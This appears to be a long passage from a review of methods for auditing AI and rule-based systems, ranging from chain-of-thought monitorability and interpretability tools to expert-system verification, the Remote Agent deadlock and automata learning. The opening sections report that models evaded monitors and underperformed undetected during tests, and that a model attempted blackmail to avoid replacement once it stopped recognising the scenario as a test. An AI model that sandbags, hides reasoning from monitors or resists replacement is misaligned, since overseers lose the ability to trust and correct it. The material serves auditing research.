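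OpenAI defines "monitorability" as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, the company acknowledged that monitorability had declined. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

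These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what the model can do more than what it ordinarily does. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI also judges Astra better aligned than its predecessor, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the monitor relied on the chain of thought, some of that improvement could reflect less revealing reasoning instead of better behaviour. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

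Future model designs may add to the problem. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before producing any text. Several of the experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

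### Translating internal activity into words

An auditor who distrusts what a model writes can try to read its internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues published one such method, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A small change to the activity in a middle layer alters the activity in the last layer, and with it the probability of each word the model might write. They measured this effect at many positions in 1,000 prompts and averaged the results into a single matrix J for each layer. To read a layer's activity h, they calculate

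softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W is the matrix the model itself uses to give every token a score, norm rescales the activity, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities form the readout. They show what the activity would tend to make the model say in general, even if it says nothing of the sort on this occasion.

The researchers tested the readouts by changing the model's activity. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before it answered. When they replaced the soccer component of the activity with an equally strong rugby component, a targeted form of patching, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time. The readout therefore identifies activity that affects what the model reports.

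They then applied the lens to the model from the Marks game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective. This is striking for a method that takes one matrix multiplication per layer, but the researchers knew which two words to count. A blind auditor would have to pick them out from a list dominated by words such as "assistant" and "chat".

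Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to infer intentions from a list of words. A model was trained on documents about cheating on coding tasks, and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its readouts on ordinary coding requests, but many had already appeared before the reinforcement learning began. These words may partly reflect the subject of the documents rather than a plan to deceive.

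Gurnee and colleagues don't think watching these readouts is enough to monitor a model. The lens shows only concepts that fit into one token, and doesn't show how they relate. The model might also carry out a well-practised behaviour without any readable words appearing in the readouts.

Natural language autoencoders can describe a network's internal activity in whole sentences. A language model called the verbaliser writes the description, and a reconstructor estimates the original activity from it. Developers train the two together to make the estimate as close as possible to the original. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors of Claude Opus 4.8 used this method to find cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

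Accurate reconstruction does not prove that a description is true. A verbaliser for the gap controller could always describe braking as "a rainy day" and cruising as "a sunny day", and a reconstructor could learn this code and recover the state perfectly. Real verbalisers are unlikely to be so arbitrary because they start by learning from summaries of the text the network has just read, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. But smaller falsehoods can survive because, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out, the training objective does not penalise a false addition if the reconstruction stays the same.

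*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work that shows the difference between identifying activity and describing it. One such system's descriptions were distinctive enough to pick out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at classifying the same activity.

Another objection is that the verbaliser may be reconstructing text near the activity it reads, text that the auditor could have read directly. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. When three versions of one model, each with a different secret, processed identical text, the verbaliser gave three different answers, so the differences must have come from the activity. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with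 Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared the activity of such models with that of the original models and recovered the secret word in most cases. On models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, their method did better than a black-box baseline but worse than the best existing methods for comparing two models.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) ranks a fixed list of candidate phrases, then replaces the model's internal activity with activity from elsewhere to check whether the ranking changes. If the ranking stayed the same, it would not depend on that activity.

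### Recognised tests and unplanted objectives

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which an assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In 71 per cent of runs the model wrote that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed internal activity associated with words such as "fictional" and "simulation", the model said so in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180. It still refused in the large majority of runs, often on ethical grounds.

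For a tester, this is another form of the sampling problem. No matter how many scenarios the tester runs, the results may not apply to real use if the model can tell it apart from a test. Anthropic has tried to reduce the difference by making the scenarios in its Petri tool more realistic, in a version released in January 2026 with 70 new scenarios.

Planted objectives may also be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, while an objective that developed gradually might be more spread out. But an unplanted objective could also be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out such a strategy for itself might reveal it in its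 chain of thought, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods and be even harder to catch.

*Would this change your answer?* leaves open whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will also help with natural ones. The forum post *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* suggests planting behaviour through a process that could plausibly produce it in practice, such as reinforcement learning that rewards cheating. The model's internal representations should then be more like those of a naturally misaligned model.

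Auditors in most of these games also know that there is something to find. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that the results of automated auditors can be sensitive to the context they receive. Knowing that a model has a secret is particularly useful context because it gives an auditor a reason to keep looking after several days without success. Someone auditing an ordinary model has no such reason, and after finding nothing for several days cannot tell whether the model is harmless or the search has failed.

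## Field experience with rule-based systems

A rule-based system seems to make discovery unnecessary, because engineers wrote down how it decides and the tester can read what they wrote. But reading rules one at a time does not show what they do together. An imaginary car has five rules for dealing with objects ahead:

- If there is thick fog, use radar alone.
- If the car is using radar alone, ignore stationary objects.
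- If an object is close and the car is not ignoring it, treat the road as blocked.
- If the road is blocked, brake.
- If the road is not blocked, hold speed.

Each rule is sensible on its own. One engineer made the car ignore stationary objects in radar-only mode because radar picks up bridges and road signs, and expected the mode to last only the second or two that a faulty camera takes to restart. Another engineer later reused the mode for fog, when cameras are little use. Together, the two rules make the car hold its speed as it approaches a stalled vehicle in fog.

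The decision depends on whether there is fog, whether an object is close and whether it is stationary. A tester can check all eight combinations of these yes-or-no inputs by hand. With n independent inputs there are 2^n combinations, so 20 inputs give 1,048,576. A computer could work through those in seconds, but a person who took ten seconds to judge each decision would need about a year and a half of full-time work.

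Testers can save effort by choosing tests that together include every pair of input values. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) describes how NASA testers did this for the planning component of a spacecraft controller. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. For the car, four tests are enough: no fog and nothing ahead; a close, stationary object in clear weather; a distant, stationary object in fog; and a close, moving object in fog. The car makes the right decision in all four, because the fault occurs only when three inputs have particular values at once.

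### Checking rules for anomalies

Expert systems are programs that apply specialists' knowledge, often written as if-then rules. In 1982, researchers at Stanford University built what Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, describes as probably the first tool for checking such rules automatically. Tools of this type look for anomalies, patterns that are suspicious whatever the rules are about:

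| Anomaly | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would never change the final conclusions | Professors have doctorates; people with doctorates are graduates; professors are graduates |
| Conflict | A possible input leads to conclusions that can't both be true | Teaching assistants are staff; enrolled teaching assistants are students; nobody can be both |
| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to its own start | People with degrees are graduates; graduates have degrees |
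| Missing case | A possible input leads to no conclusion | Brake if the gap is below 1 second; hold speed if it is above 2 seconds |

A Lockheed tool called EVA checks whether a rule is redundant by removing it, assuming its conditions are true and trying to derive its conclusion from the remaining rules. For example, the rule that professors are graduates is redundant if EVA can derive it from the rules that professors have doctorates and that people with doctorates are graduates. EVA finds circularity by listing the chain of rules behind each conclusion and looking for a rule that appears twice.

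COVER, a tool from Concordia University and Bell Canada, finds missing cases by generating combinations of inputs, smallest first, and checking whether any rule covers them. It combines only inputs that the rules already connect, which keeps the number of combinations manageable. If the engineers never connected two inputs that matter in combination, COVER may miss the gap too.

KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Labs, finds conflicts by working upwards from the inputs. For every conclusion, it calculates the smallest combinations of inputs that lead there, then checks whether incompatible conclusions can arise together. The same calculation for the car gives:

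| Conclusion | Inputs that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Use radar alone | fog |
| Ignore the object | fog and stationary |
| Road blocked, so brake | close and no fog, or close and moving |
| Hold speed | nothing close, or fog and stationary |

The rules don't conflict, because no input leads to both braking and holding speed. They contain no loop, every rule makes a difference, and every input leads to a decision. The rules pass all four checks, but the car will still drive into a stalled vehicle. Meseguer and Preece, in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems with Formal Specifications*, compare such checks to confirming that a numerical program never produces a number too large to store. This is useful to know, but the program's answers may still be completely wrong.

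The table is more useful than the verdict because its last row shows that fog and a stationary object are enough to make the car hold speed, however close the object is. This is hard to see from the five rules. EVA could also find the fault if an engineer declared that "close object" and "hold speed" must never occur together. The engineer would have to think of that requirement first, but it is much easier to think of than the fault.

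These calculations can take a long time. Each input in a combination may be true, false or irrelevant, so n inputs allow up to 3^n combinations, or about 847 billion for 25 inputs. Ginsberg argued that the number would rarely get that large, because a designer would have to write rules that distinguished all those combinations. If he is right, discovering what a set of rules does will rarely take vastly more work than writing it.

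A few chained rules can produce a great many combinations. Suppose a car may start only if it passes 20 checks, and there are two ways to pass each one. This takes only 41 rules, two for each check and one to combine the results, but 1,048,576 minimal combinations of inputs let the car start. Real systems have been easier to check. KB-Reducer took ten hours to check 570 rules and generated 35,000 combinations. Boeing later used a newer version on seven of its systems, and none came near the worst case.

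### What the checks found in delivered systems

Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, ran COVER on five expert systems that their developers had finished testing and delivered to users. It still found errors. One rule in a NASA fault-diagnosis system could never apply because it required a control to be off while a gyroscope was on, a combination that could not occur. The developers had written "off" where they meant "on".

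Another of the systems planned patients' care for the UK health service. One of its rules concluded that a homeless patient was not going home. A second rule marked every question about the patient's home as irrelevant if the patient was homeless. Both rules seem reasonable, but the system counted "going home" as one of those questions, so for a homeless patient it gave two incompatible answers, "no" and "irrelevant".

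Some anomalies were deliberate. In a Bell Canada system for diagnosing equipment faults, one rule applied when four particular alarm lamps were lit, and another when three of those four were lit. The two rules recommended replacing different sets of circuit cards, and both applied when all four lamps were lit. The software used whichever rule came first in the file, so the designers put the more specific one first. This made the order of the rules part of the decision model, although this wasn't written in any of the rules. A tester who didn't know how the software chose between rules could not have predicted its advice, and a maintainer who sorted the file could have changed that advice by accident.

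Because of cases like this, somebody has to review each anomaly. In the figures Menzies and Pecheur reproduce for the five systems, 14 of 73 reports that one rule made another unnecessary revealed errors, as did 33 of 75 reports of missing cases. They also give 20 errors among 24 reports of circularity, but that figure is doubtful. Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, lists only four cases of circularity in the same systems, and Preece and Shinghal consider circularity one of the anomalies least likely to indicate an error. Most likely, four of the 24 loops were errors and the designers had intended the other 20.

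Preece and Shinghal found that the simplest checks, such as looking for a condition that nothing can satisfy, were the most useful. These checks take time roughly proportional to the number of rules, and the problems they flag are usually real errors.

To measure what such checks miss, researchers can plant faults and count how many each method finds. Preece describes an experiment of this kind at the University of Minnesota, on a system of 41 rules for manufacturing computer chips:

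| Method | Specification faults found | Design faults found | Implementation faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly checker | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Tests chosen to exercise every part | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Tests chosen from the requirements | 75% | 92% | 62% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to anomaly checking, because the checker only compared pairs of rules, so it could not follow chains, and the system was small enough to test exhaustively. COVER's results show that anomaly checks can find errors that ordinary testing has missed. Meseguer and Preece note that human inspectors usually can't spot errors that arise from several rules in a chain, so reading the rules is not a good substitute for either method.

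### The Remote Agent deadlock

In May 1999, NASA let an AI system called Remote Agent control its Deep Space 1 probe. A planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule, an executive sent commands to carry it out, and a diagnosis component called Livingstone monitored the spacecraft's health. The executive stopped within a day, despite what Menzies and Pecheur describe as a year of extensive testing.

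*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, explains what went wrong. The executive ran several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. One thread checked a counter for new events and, if there were none, slept until the next one. In flight, an event arrived after the check but before the thread went to sleep, so the thread missed it. Another thread was waiting for a signal that only the sleeping thread could send. Each was now waiting for the other, which is called a deadlock.

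The fault had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. Testers can choose a system's inputs, but they usually can't choose the order in which its threads run. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a deadlock may occur only in one particular order. That order can also depend on what else the computer is running. Of the roughly 611 pre-launch tests that Menzies and Pecheur list, only 22 used all the flight software.

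The fault was in how the executive handled concurrent threads, not in the constraints the planner used to build its schedules, so a tester could have approved every constraint and still missed it. As with the order of the Bell Canada rules, the system's behavior depends partly on the software that runs the rules. A decision model that leaves out that software can therefore be wrong even if it includes every rule.

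The Remote Agent team found the cause by late afternoon on the day they noticed the problem. They restarted the system that Friday and completed the remaining 30 per cent of the objectives. They had written a correction, but mission staff decided not to install it, because nobody had tested it enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again.

### Model checking and its three costs

A model checker can find faults like this because it controls the order in which threads run. It starts from a model's initial state and follows every possible next step until it has visited every reachable state or found a violation of a requirement. If it finds a violation, it lists the steps that led there.

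In 1997, two years before the flight, NASA researchers used a model checker called SPIN on another part of the executive. They found five errors, one with the same pattern as the later deadlock. They did not catch the deadlock itself, because the developers wrote the faulty code after the study ended.

Menzies and Pecheur divide the work of model checking into writing, running and rewriting. Someone first has to write a model of the system and state the requirements in a form the checker accepts. The researchers in 1997 wrote their model by reading the source code, reducing about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines, although engineers can also check a state machine learned from queries. According to Havelund and colleagues, this took 12 person-weeks spread over six calendar weeks. Menzies and Pecheur give 1.5 work-months, which is closer to the six calendar weeks than to the 12 person-weeks.

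Requirements can also be awkward to write. For example, "The lift door opens at most twice between two floors" becomes a long formula with several nested conditions about time. Engineers can now fill in a template that produces the formula.

In the 1997 study, the checker took between half a second and 20 seconds per model, and the models had at most about 200,000 states. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system, so engineers often have to simplify the model and try again. For example, a counter that grows without limit gives a model infinitely many states. In a later model of the deadlock, the researchers made the counter go back to zero after reaching 2. This left few enough states to check, but it also made the counter look unchanged after exactly three new events. A simplification like this can create a false error, and other simplifications can hide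 a real one.

The 1997 study is also a rare measured example of recovering a decision model from existing code. All five errors in the model were also in the Lisp program, but the researchers acknowledge that their simplifications may have hidden others. They do not report how long the original code took to write, so the study does not show whether recovering the model took more work than designing the program.

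Recovery can be much faster when the question is narrow. After the deadlock, some of the same researchers tried to find it over a weekend without talking to the team that had already found it. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Another built a small model from them, and the checker found the deadlock. Simplifying the code took about two hours. However, the researchers knew that a failure had occurred and roughly which components were involved, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

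Software can do part of this work. Program slicing keeps only the code that can affect a chosen variable, such as the brake command. Other tools translate code directly into a checker's language. Language models could presumably draft such translations too, but engineers would still have to confirm that each translation behaves like the code.

### When the rules are already a model

Menzies and Pecheur argue that some AI systems are easier to model check than ordinary software. Their examples are declarative systems, in which engineers write down facts and relationships and a general-purpose interpreter works out what to do with them. The interpreter runs this high-level description itself, which avoids a problem in ordinary software, where a design document may no longer match the code.

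Livingstone's declarative models list the normal and faulty modes of each component, how commands change those modes and how the modes affect the sensors. Pecheur and Reid Simmons wrote a program that translates these models for a model checker called SMV and translates any violation back into Livingstone's terms. Engineers at the Kennedy Space Center used the program on a model of equipment for making rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. The model had about 10^50 states, but SMV could check it in less than a minute. SMV can represent huge sets of states as logical formulas instead of listing them, and this model suited it well because every state was within three steps of the start. Declarative models are often fairly small anyway, because large ones slow down the AI's own reasoning much as they slow down a model checker.

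Two other NASA researchers, Martin Feather and Ben Smith, used a simpler method on Remote Agent's planner. They automatically turned each plan into database rows and each constraint into a database query, then ran the queries to check whether the plan broke any constraint. They could therefore judge any number of plans without knowing the right plan in advance.

Both methods rely on the declarative description being correct. If an engineer leaves out a constraint, the planner and the database will both accept a plan that breaks it. Neither method checks the code that carries out the plans, which is where Remote Agent failed.

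## Field experience with learning models of industrial software

A tester can test a set of rules together with the software that runs them by learning a state machine from the running system and checking the learned model. In 1999, Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis proposed a way to do this called black-box checking, which can find a fault when the tester has learned only a small part of the model. Engineers have since learned models of software from printers, cars and computer networks. These cases show that learning can work on industrial code, but they don't show how often it does.

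### How black-box checking works

The tester writes down a requirement and then repeats these steps:

1. Learn a provisional state machine from queries, for example with L*.
2. Use a model checker to look for a sequence of inputs on which this model breaks the requirement.
3. If there is one, run it on the real system. If the system does what the model predicted, report a fault. If not, the sequence is a counterexample, so use it to correct the model and return to step 2.
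4. If there is none, run conformance tests. If the system and the model disagree on a test, correct the model and return to step 2. If they agree on all of them, stop without having found a fault.

For the lockout controller, whose light stays off for good after three brakes in a row, L* gives a model with two of the five states after five queries. Suppose the requirement is that the first press after a brake must not turn the light on. The two-state model violates this requirement because it predicts that a brake followed by a press will turn the light on. The tester tries that sequence on the real controller as the sixth query, and the light comes on, which confirms the fault. Learning the complete model would have taken 34 queries as well as conformance tests.

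A false alarm also helps the tester correct the model. Suppose the requirement is that three brakes in a row must lock the light off. The model violates it because it contains no lockout. The tester runs three brakes and a press on the real controller, and the light stays off, which shows that the error is in the model. The tester has found this counterexample with one query instead of up to 47 conformance tests. By helping to find counterexamples, the written requirement partly replaces the teacher in Angluin's method.

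This shortcut does not work for some faults. Suppose a press straight after a brake must always turn the light on. The real controller violates this requirement after three brakes, but the two-state model never does, so the tester has to find the lockout by conformance testing.

### How many queries it saves

According to Pellen and colleagues, most engineers who combine learning with model checking wait for the final model before checking it. In December 2025, Pellen's team published the first systematic evaluation of how much sooner testers find faults by checking every provisional model. An earlier estimate, based on a single lift controller, was that finding a fault takes between 0.003 and 7 per cent of the time needed to learn the full model.

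The experiments used 77 models of real software, including Bluetooth devices, remote-login servers, programs that encrypt network traffic, and controllers from ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines. Each experiment ran 50 times with different random choices. Where the full model could be learned, black-box checking found a violation with, on average, 3.4 per cent of the queries needed to learn the full model first. Most of the saving was in conformance tests. Black-box checking needed 1.9 per cent of those and 27.2 per cent of the learning queries.

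The method also worked on systems too large to learn completely in the time allowed:

| System | States in full model | Average states learned | Average queries | Violated requirements found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.1.1b client (encryption) | 387 | 17 | 24,408 | 9 of 9 |
| Scandium 2.0.0-M16 server (encryption) | 1,007 | 46 | 3,949 | 9 of 10 |
| M65 (based on an ASML controller) | 3,966 | 29 | 3,788 | 5 of 5 |

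Pellen and colleagues found 94 per cent of the violations across the 30 ASML-based systems. Kruger and colleagues had earlier learned complete models of only 15 of these systems.

The 3.4 per cent figure covers only requirements that the system breaks. If the system meets a requirement, there is no violation to find, and the tester has to decide when to stop looking. The benchmarks also favour the method, because all 77 models came from earlier learning projects. The collection therefore leaves out any system that those projects failed to learn and any fault they missed.

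Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with tests generated from the requirement alone, using 27 pairs of a system and a requirement it violates. Black-box checking found all 27 violations in every run. The requirement-based tests found 19 in at least one run but only seven in every run, although the method could use ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries. However, each test had only twice as many steps as the requirement had states. A requirement with three states therefore got six-step tests, which cannot reveal a fault that takes ten steps to reach.

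Longer systematic tests quickly become impractical. Some of the benchmarks have nearly 200 possible inputs, and 200 inputs can form eight million sequences of three.

### A printer controller with 3,410 states

The Engine Status Manager is a software component in Océ printers and copiers. *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software* (Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues, 2015) describes learning a model of it with 3,410 states and 77 inputs. This took around 60 million queries, or about 230 for each combination of state and input.

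The main difficulty was finding counterexamples. LearnLib, an open-source library of learning algorithms, built provisional models effectively but couldn't find the errors in some of them. None of the existing conformance tests that were tried could find them either.

The W-method ends its tests with fixed sequences that tell states apart, which multiplies the number of tests. Smeenk and colleagues instead used an algorithm by David Lee and Yannakakis that chooses each input in the ending based on the outputs so far. This can't always identify a state. In the lockout controller, for example, a press turns the light on from "off", "one brake" and "two brakes" alike, and afterwards no input will show which of the three it was. So they added ordinary sequences for the pairs of states the algorithm couldn't tell apart. On average, they needed only three queries to verify a state.

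They also built a model directly from the component's software and showed that it was equivalent to the learned one. This is the strongest check on a learned model in any of these cases because it covers every possible sequence of inputs, but it needed the source code. A tester with only black-box access could have learned the same 3,410 states but could not have proved that there were no more.

### Lane-change software that defeated L*

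Selvaraj, Farooqui and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Learning Formal Models from Autonomous Driving Software*, tried to learn a model of a component that manages the stages of an automatic lane change. The component was still under development. Its designers had drawn it as a state machine with seven states, so it was far smaller than the printer controller.

The component calls ten functions in other parts of the software before it decides what to do. The researchers replaced each call with a yes-or-no input so that they could test the component on its own. The component also receives a request to move left, move right or stay in lane. Together, these make 2^10 × 3 = 3,072 possible inputs. The researchers could rule out half of them as having no effect.

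| Learner | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L* | 1,536 | ran out of memory; had 8 states after 13 hours and about 500,000 queries |
| L* | 192 | ran out of memory |
| L* | 12 | learned a complete model |
| Modular Plant Learner | 1,536 | learned a complete model in 68 seconds |

The Modular Plant Learner needs white-box access because it reads the component's variables to identify the component's state, whereas L* identifies the state by trying further inputs. It starts in the initial state, tries every input, and queues any new combination of variable values to explore. It found 37 such combinations, so it made at most about 57,000 attempts. Merging the combinations that always led to the same behaviour left six states.

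The number of inputs was the main obstacle for L*. Selvaraj and colleagues estimate the worst-case number of queries as the number of inputs multiplied by the cube of the number of states. For six states, that is about 330,000 queries with 1,536 inputs and about 2,600 with 12. However, L* had exceeded the larger estimate by the time its model had eight states, and the model was still incomplete. In theory, L* should never propose more states than the smallest correct model has, so the two learners may not have been learning exactly the same behaviour. Selvaraj and colleagues don't explain the difference.

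To reduce 1,536 inputs to 12, the researchers first used the design requirements to combine yes-or-no inputs that mattered only in the same state. They then studied the component's decision logic and found that it used only four combinations of the six remaining yes-or-no inputs. By then, they had discovered much of the decision model by reading the logic. They acknowledge that such simplification is error-prone. The learned model would omit any fault triggered by a discarded combination.

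They also tried sending each input value separately, which reduced the number of distinct inputs to 23. But the model then needed extra states to remember the values received so far, and neither learner could finish.

The learned model closely matched the design. It has six states instead of seven because two of the designers' states always lead to the same behavior. The designers named one of the seven "State_Finished", and no query could have recovered that name or the reason for having a separate state.

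The learned model reassuringly contained a fault that the developers already knew about, but the researchers found no new ones. They checked the model by comparing simulations by hand, and they acknowledge that they studied only one piece of code, which they already knew well. They don't report how long they spent replacing the function calls and connecting the learner to the software, and the 68 seconds don't include that time.

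### Comparing an old system with its replacement

A company that replaces old control software may have no reliable description of what the old version does. In *Refactoring of legacy software using model learning and equivalence checking*, Schuts, Hooman and Vaandrager describe one approach to this problem, used at the electronics company Philips. They learned one model from the old version of a control component and another from its replacement, then used a model checker to compare them.

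Comparing learned models of the old and new versions partly solves the oracle problem, since the old version supplies the expected answers. If the models disagree on an input sequence, engineers can run it on both versions and decide which is right. They don't have to read either model in full, which would be hard with thousands of states. But the comparison won't reveal a fault that both versions share or that both learners miss.

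### Cars, protocols and online shops

Rahman and Eisty reviewed research on learning-based testing, a broader family of methods that includes black-box checking. Their search returned 819 results, including duplicates. After screening these and following citations, they kept 52 papers. The systems in those papers include Android apps, a credit-risk calculator, an exhaust-measuring device and brake-by-wire software, which sends braking commands electronically.

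Many of the industrial cases use LBTest, a tool developed by Karl Meinke and Muddassar Sindhu. Meinke and co-workers tested four vehicle systems from Scania and Volvo: braking, steering, remote engine start and the fuel-level display. In tests with planted faults, LBTest detected more than piTest, the industrial tool they compared it with. Another team used LBTest on a Volvo braking system, a financial service and an e-commerce server, and found faults in all three. The e-commerce server had been in development for a long time, so faults were less likely to remain in it.

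A 2016 assessment of LBTest on vehicle control units, which the review attributes to Sophia, found that the tool caught eight of ten planted errors. But 23 per cent of the requirements couldn't be put in a form suitable for black-box testing, and most of the rest had to be rewritten because they left out assumptions about the inputs or described contradictory situations. Correcting the requirements is probably worth doing anyway, but query counts don't include that work.

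Network protocols suit model learning well because a public standard specifies what each message should do. One team found 17 faults in servers that use MQTT, a protocol for passing messages between connected devices. Another found that Linux and Windows broke the published standard for TCP, which carries most internet traffic. A third learned models of five Bluetooth devices, and the models differed enough to identify a device from its behaviour.

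The review is better evidence of the range of applications than of how well the methods work. Rahman and Eisty describe most of the approaches as theoretical and confined to experiments, and some of the test systems were only simple numerical functions. They don't grade the studies or combine their results. They searched for the phrase "Learning-Based Testing", so their 52 papers leave out relevant work published under other names, including the Océ and lane-change studies.

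Using fewer tests doesn't always save time. On a simplified model of TCP, Meinke and a colleague found errors with far fewer tests than random testing, but took slightly longer because their program did more work to choose each test.

### What the query counts leave out

Before learning can start, somebody has to reduce the system's inputs to a short list. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, propose a systematic way of doing this when a design model already exists. Their example is a controller for a driverless freight train. It estimates where the train would stop if it started braking in the next cycle, and compares that point with the end of the permitted track:

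| Predicted stopping point | Required behaviour |
|---|---|
| More than 200 m before the end | may accelerate |
| Up to 200 m before the end | must not accelerate |
| At or beyond the end | must brake |

Each row becomes one abstract input, and the tester picks an actual distance for it, such as 250 m or 150 m. Tests at these distances would not reveal that a programmer had typed 180 m instead of 200 m, because the controller would still behave correctly at both. So the guarantee Eder and colleagues offer depends on assumptions about how the conditions in the code might be wrong, and on a limit on the number of states. They propose checking these assumptions by analysing the source code, which developers of safety-critical systems must make available. Their proposal is for testing against a known design, so they don't measure how well it works on an unknown system.

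Resetting the system can take longer than all the other steps of learning combined. If each of the 60 million queries in the Océ study had required a one-second restart, the restarts alone would have taken nearly two years. Pellen and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating their 77 systems, so their percentages refer to numbers of queries, not hours on real equipment.

A tester also has to decide how long to wait before recording that the system gave no response. Waiting a tenth of a second per query would add 69 days to 60 million queries. If the wait is too short, the learner may record a slow reply as silence or as a response to the next input, and add states that don't exist. The MQTT team had long running times and inconsistent responses, and had to analyse the apparent faults by hand.

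Some learning programs can handle random behaviour by counting how often each response occurs. AALpy, a library of learning algorithms that von Berg and Aichernig have extended, estimates the probability of a response by dividing the number of times an input produced it in a given state by the number of times the input was tried in that state. If a faulty car alarm sounds on 90 of 100 occasions when someone opens a door of the locked car, the model gives it a 90 per cent chance of sounding. But AALpy assumes that the current state, the input and the response together determine the next state. This assumption fails if the alarm sometimes jams after sounding, because the same response can then lead to different states.

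### Why control logic is easier than perception

Control logic often has a modest number of states and responds to events that engineers have already named, such as a lane-change request. Much of the difficulty lies in how earlier events affect later decisions, which a state machine describes.

A perception network that classifies each camera image separately has no memory, so a state machine of it needs only one state. The difficulty is all in the inputs, because even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has about 10^120 possible versions. Sorting the images into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" would shorten the list of inputs, but that is the same classification the tester is trying to check.

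In the lane-change study, the researchers replaced the component's calls to other functions with yes-or-no inputs. This let them learn how the component responds to each answer, but not whether the answers are right. If one of those functions wrongly reported that the next lane was clear, the car would change lanes into another vehicle even if the learned model were perfect.

Testers can apply a loop similar to black-box checking to a classifier if they use a surrogate instead of a state machine. Rahman and Eisty describe MLCheck, a program that fits a decision tree or a neural network to the model under test, then uses a logic solver to find inputs on which this surrogate breaks a requirement. It adds these inputs to its tests and refits the surrogate. This method does not need a short list of inputs, but the tester still has to state the requirement in terms of the inputs, which is easier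 for a loan applicant's income than for the pixels that show a pedestrian.

### Which attempts get published

*LearnLib 10 Years Later* (2025) cites nine references as "success stories" that show the practical relevance of learning state machines. A test manager deciding whether to try the method would also need to know how many attempts failed, but researchers have less reason to publish failures than successes.

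The lane-change paper is especially useful because it reports the failures of L* in detail. Without a second learner that could read the component's variables, the researchers might have had only a failure to report, and perhaps no paper. Smeenk and colleagues also describe methods that failed, but they too eventually found one that worked.

Many of the results also come from people who know the tools unusually well. Frits Vaandrager is an author of the Océ study, the Philips study and the 2025 evaluation, and Meinke is an author of at least ten of the 52 papers in the review. An ordinary test team might take longer or give up sooner. A company could measure the success rate by choosing a set of components before trying to learn any of them, then reporting the hours spent and the outcome for each.
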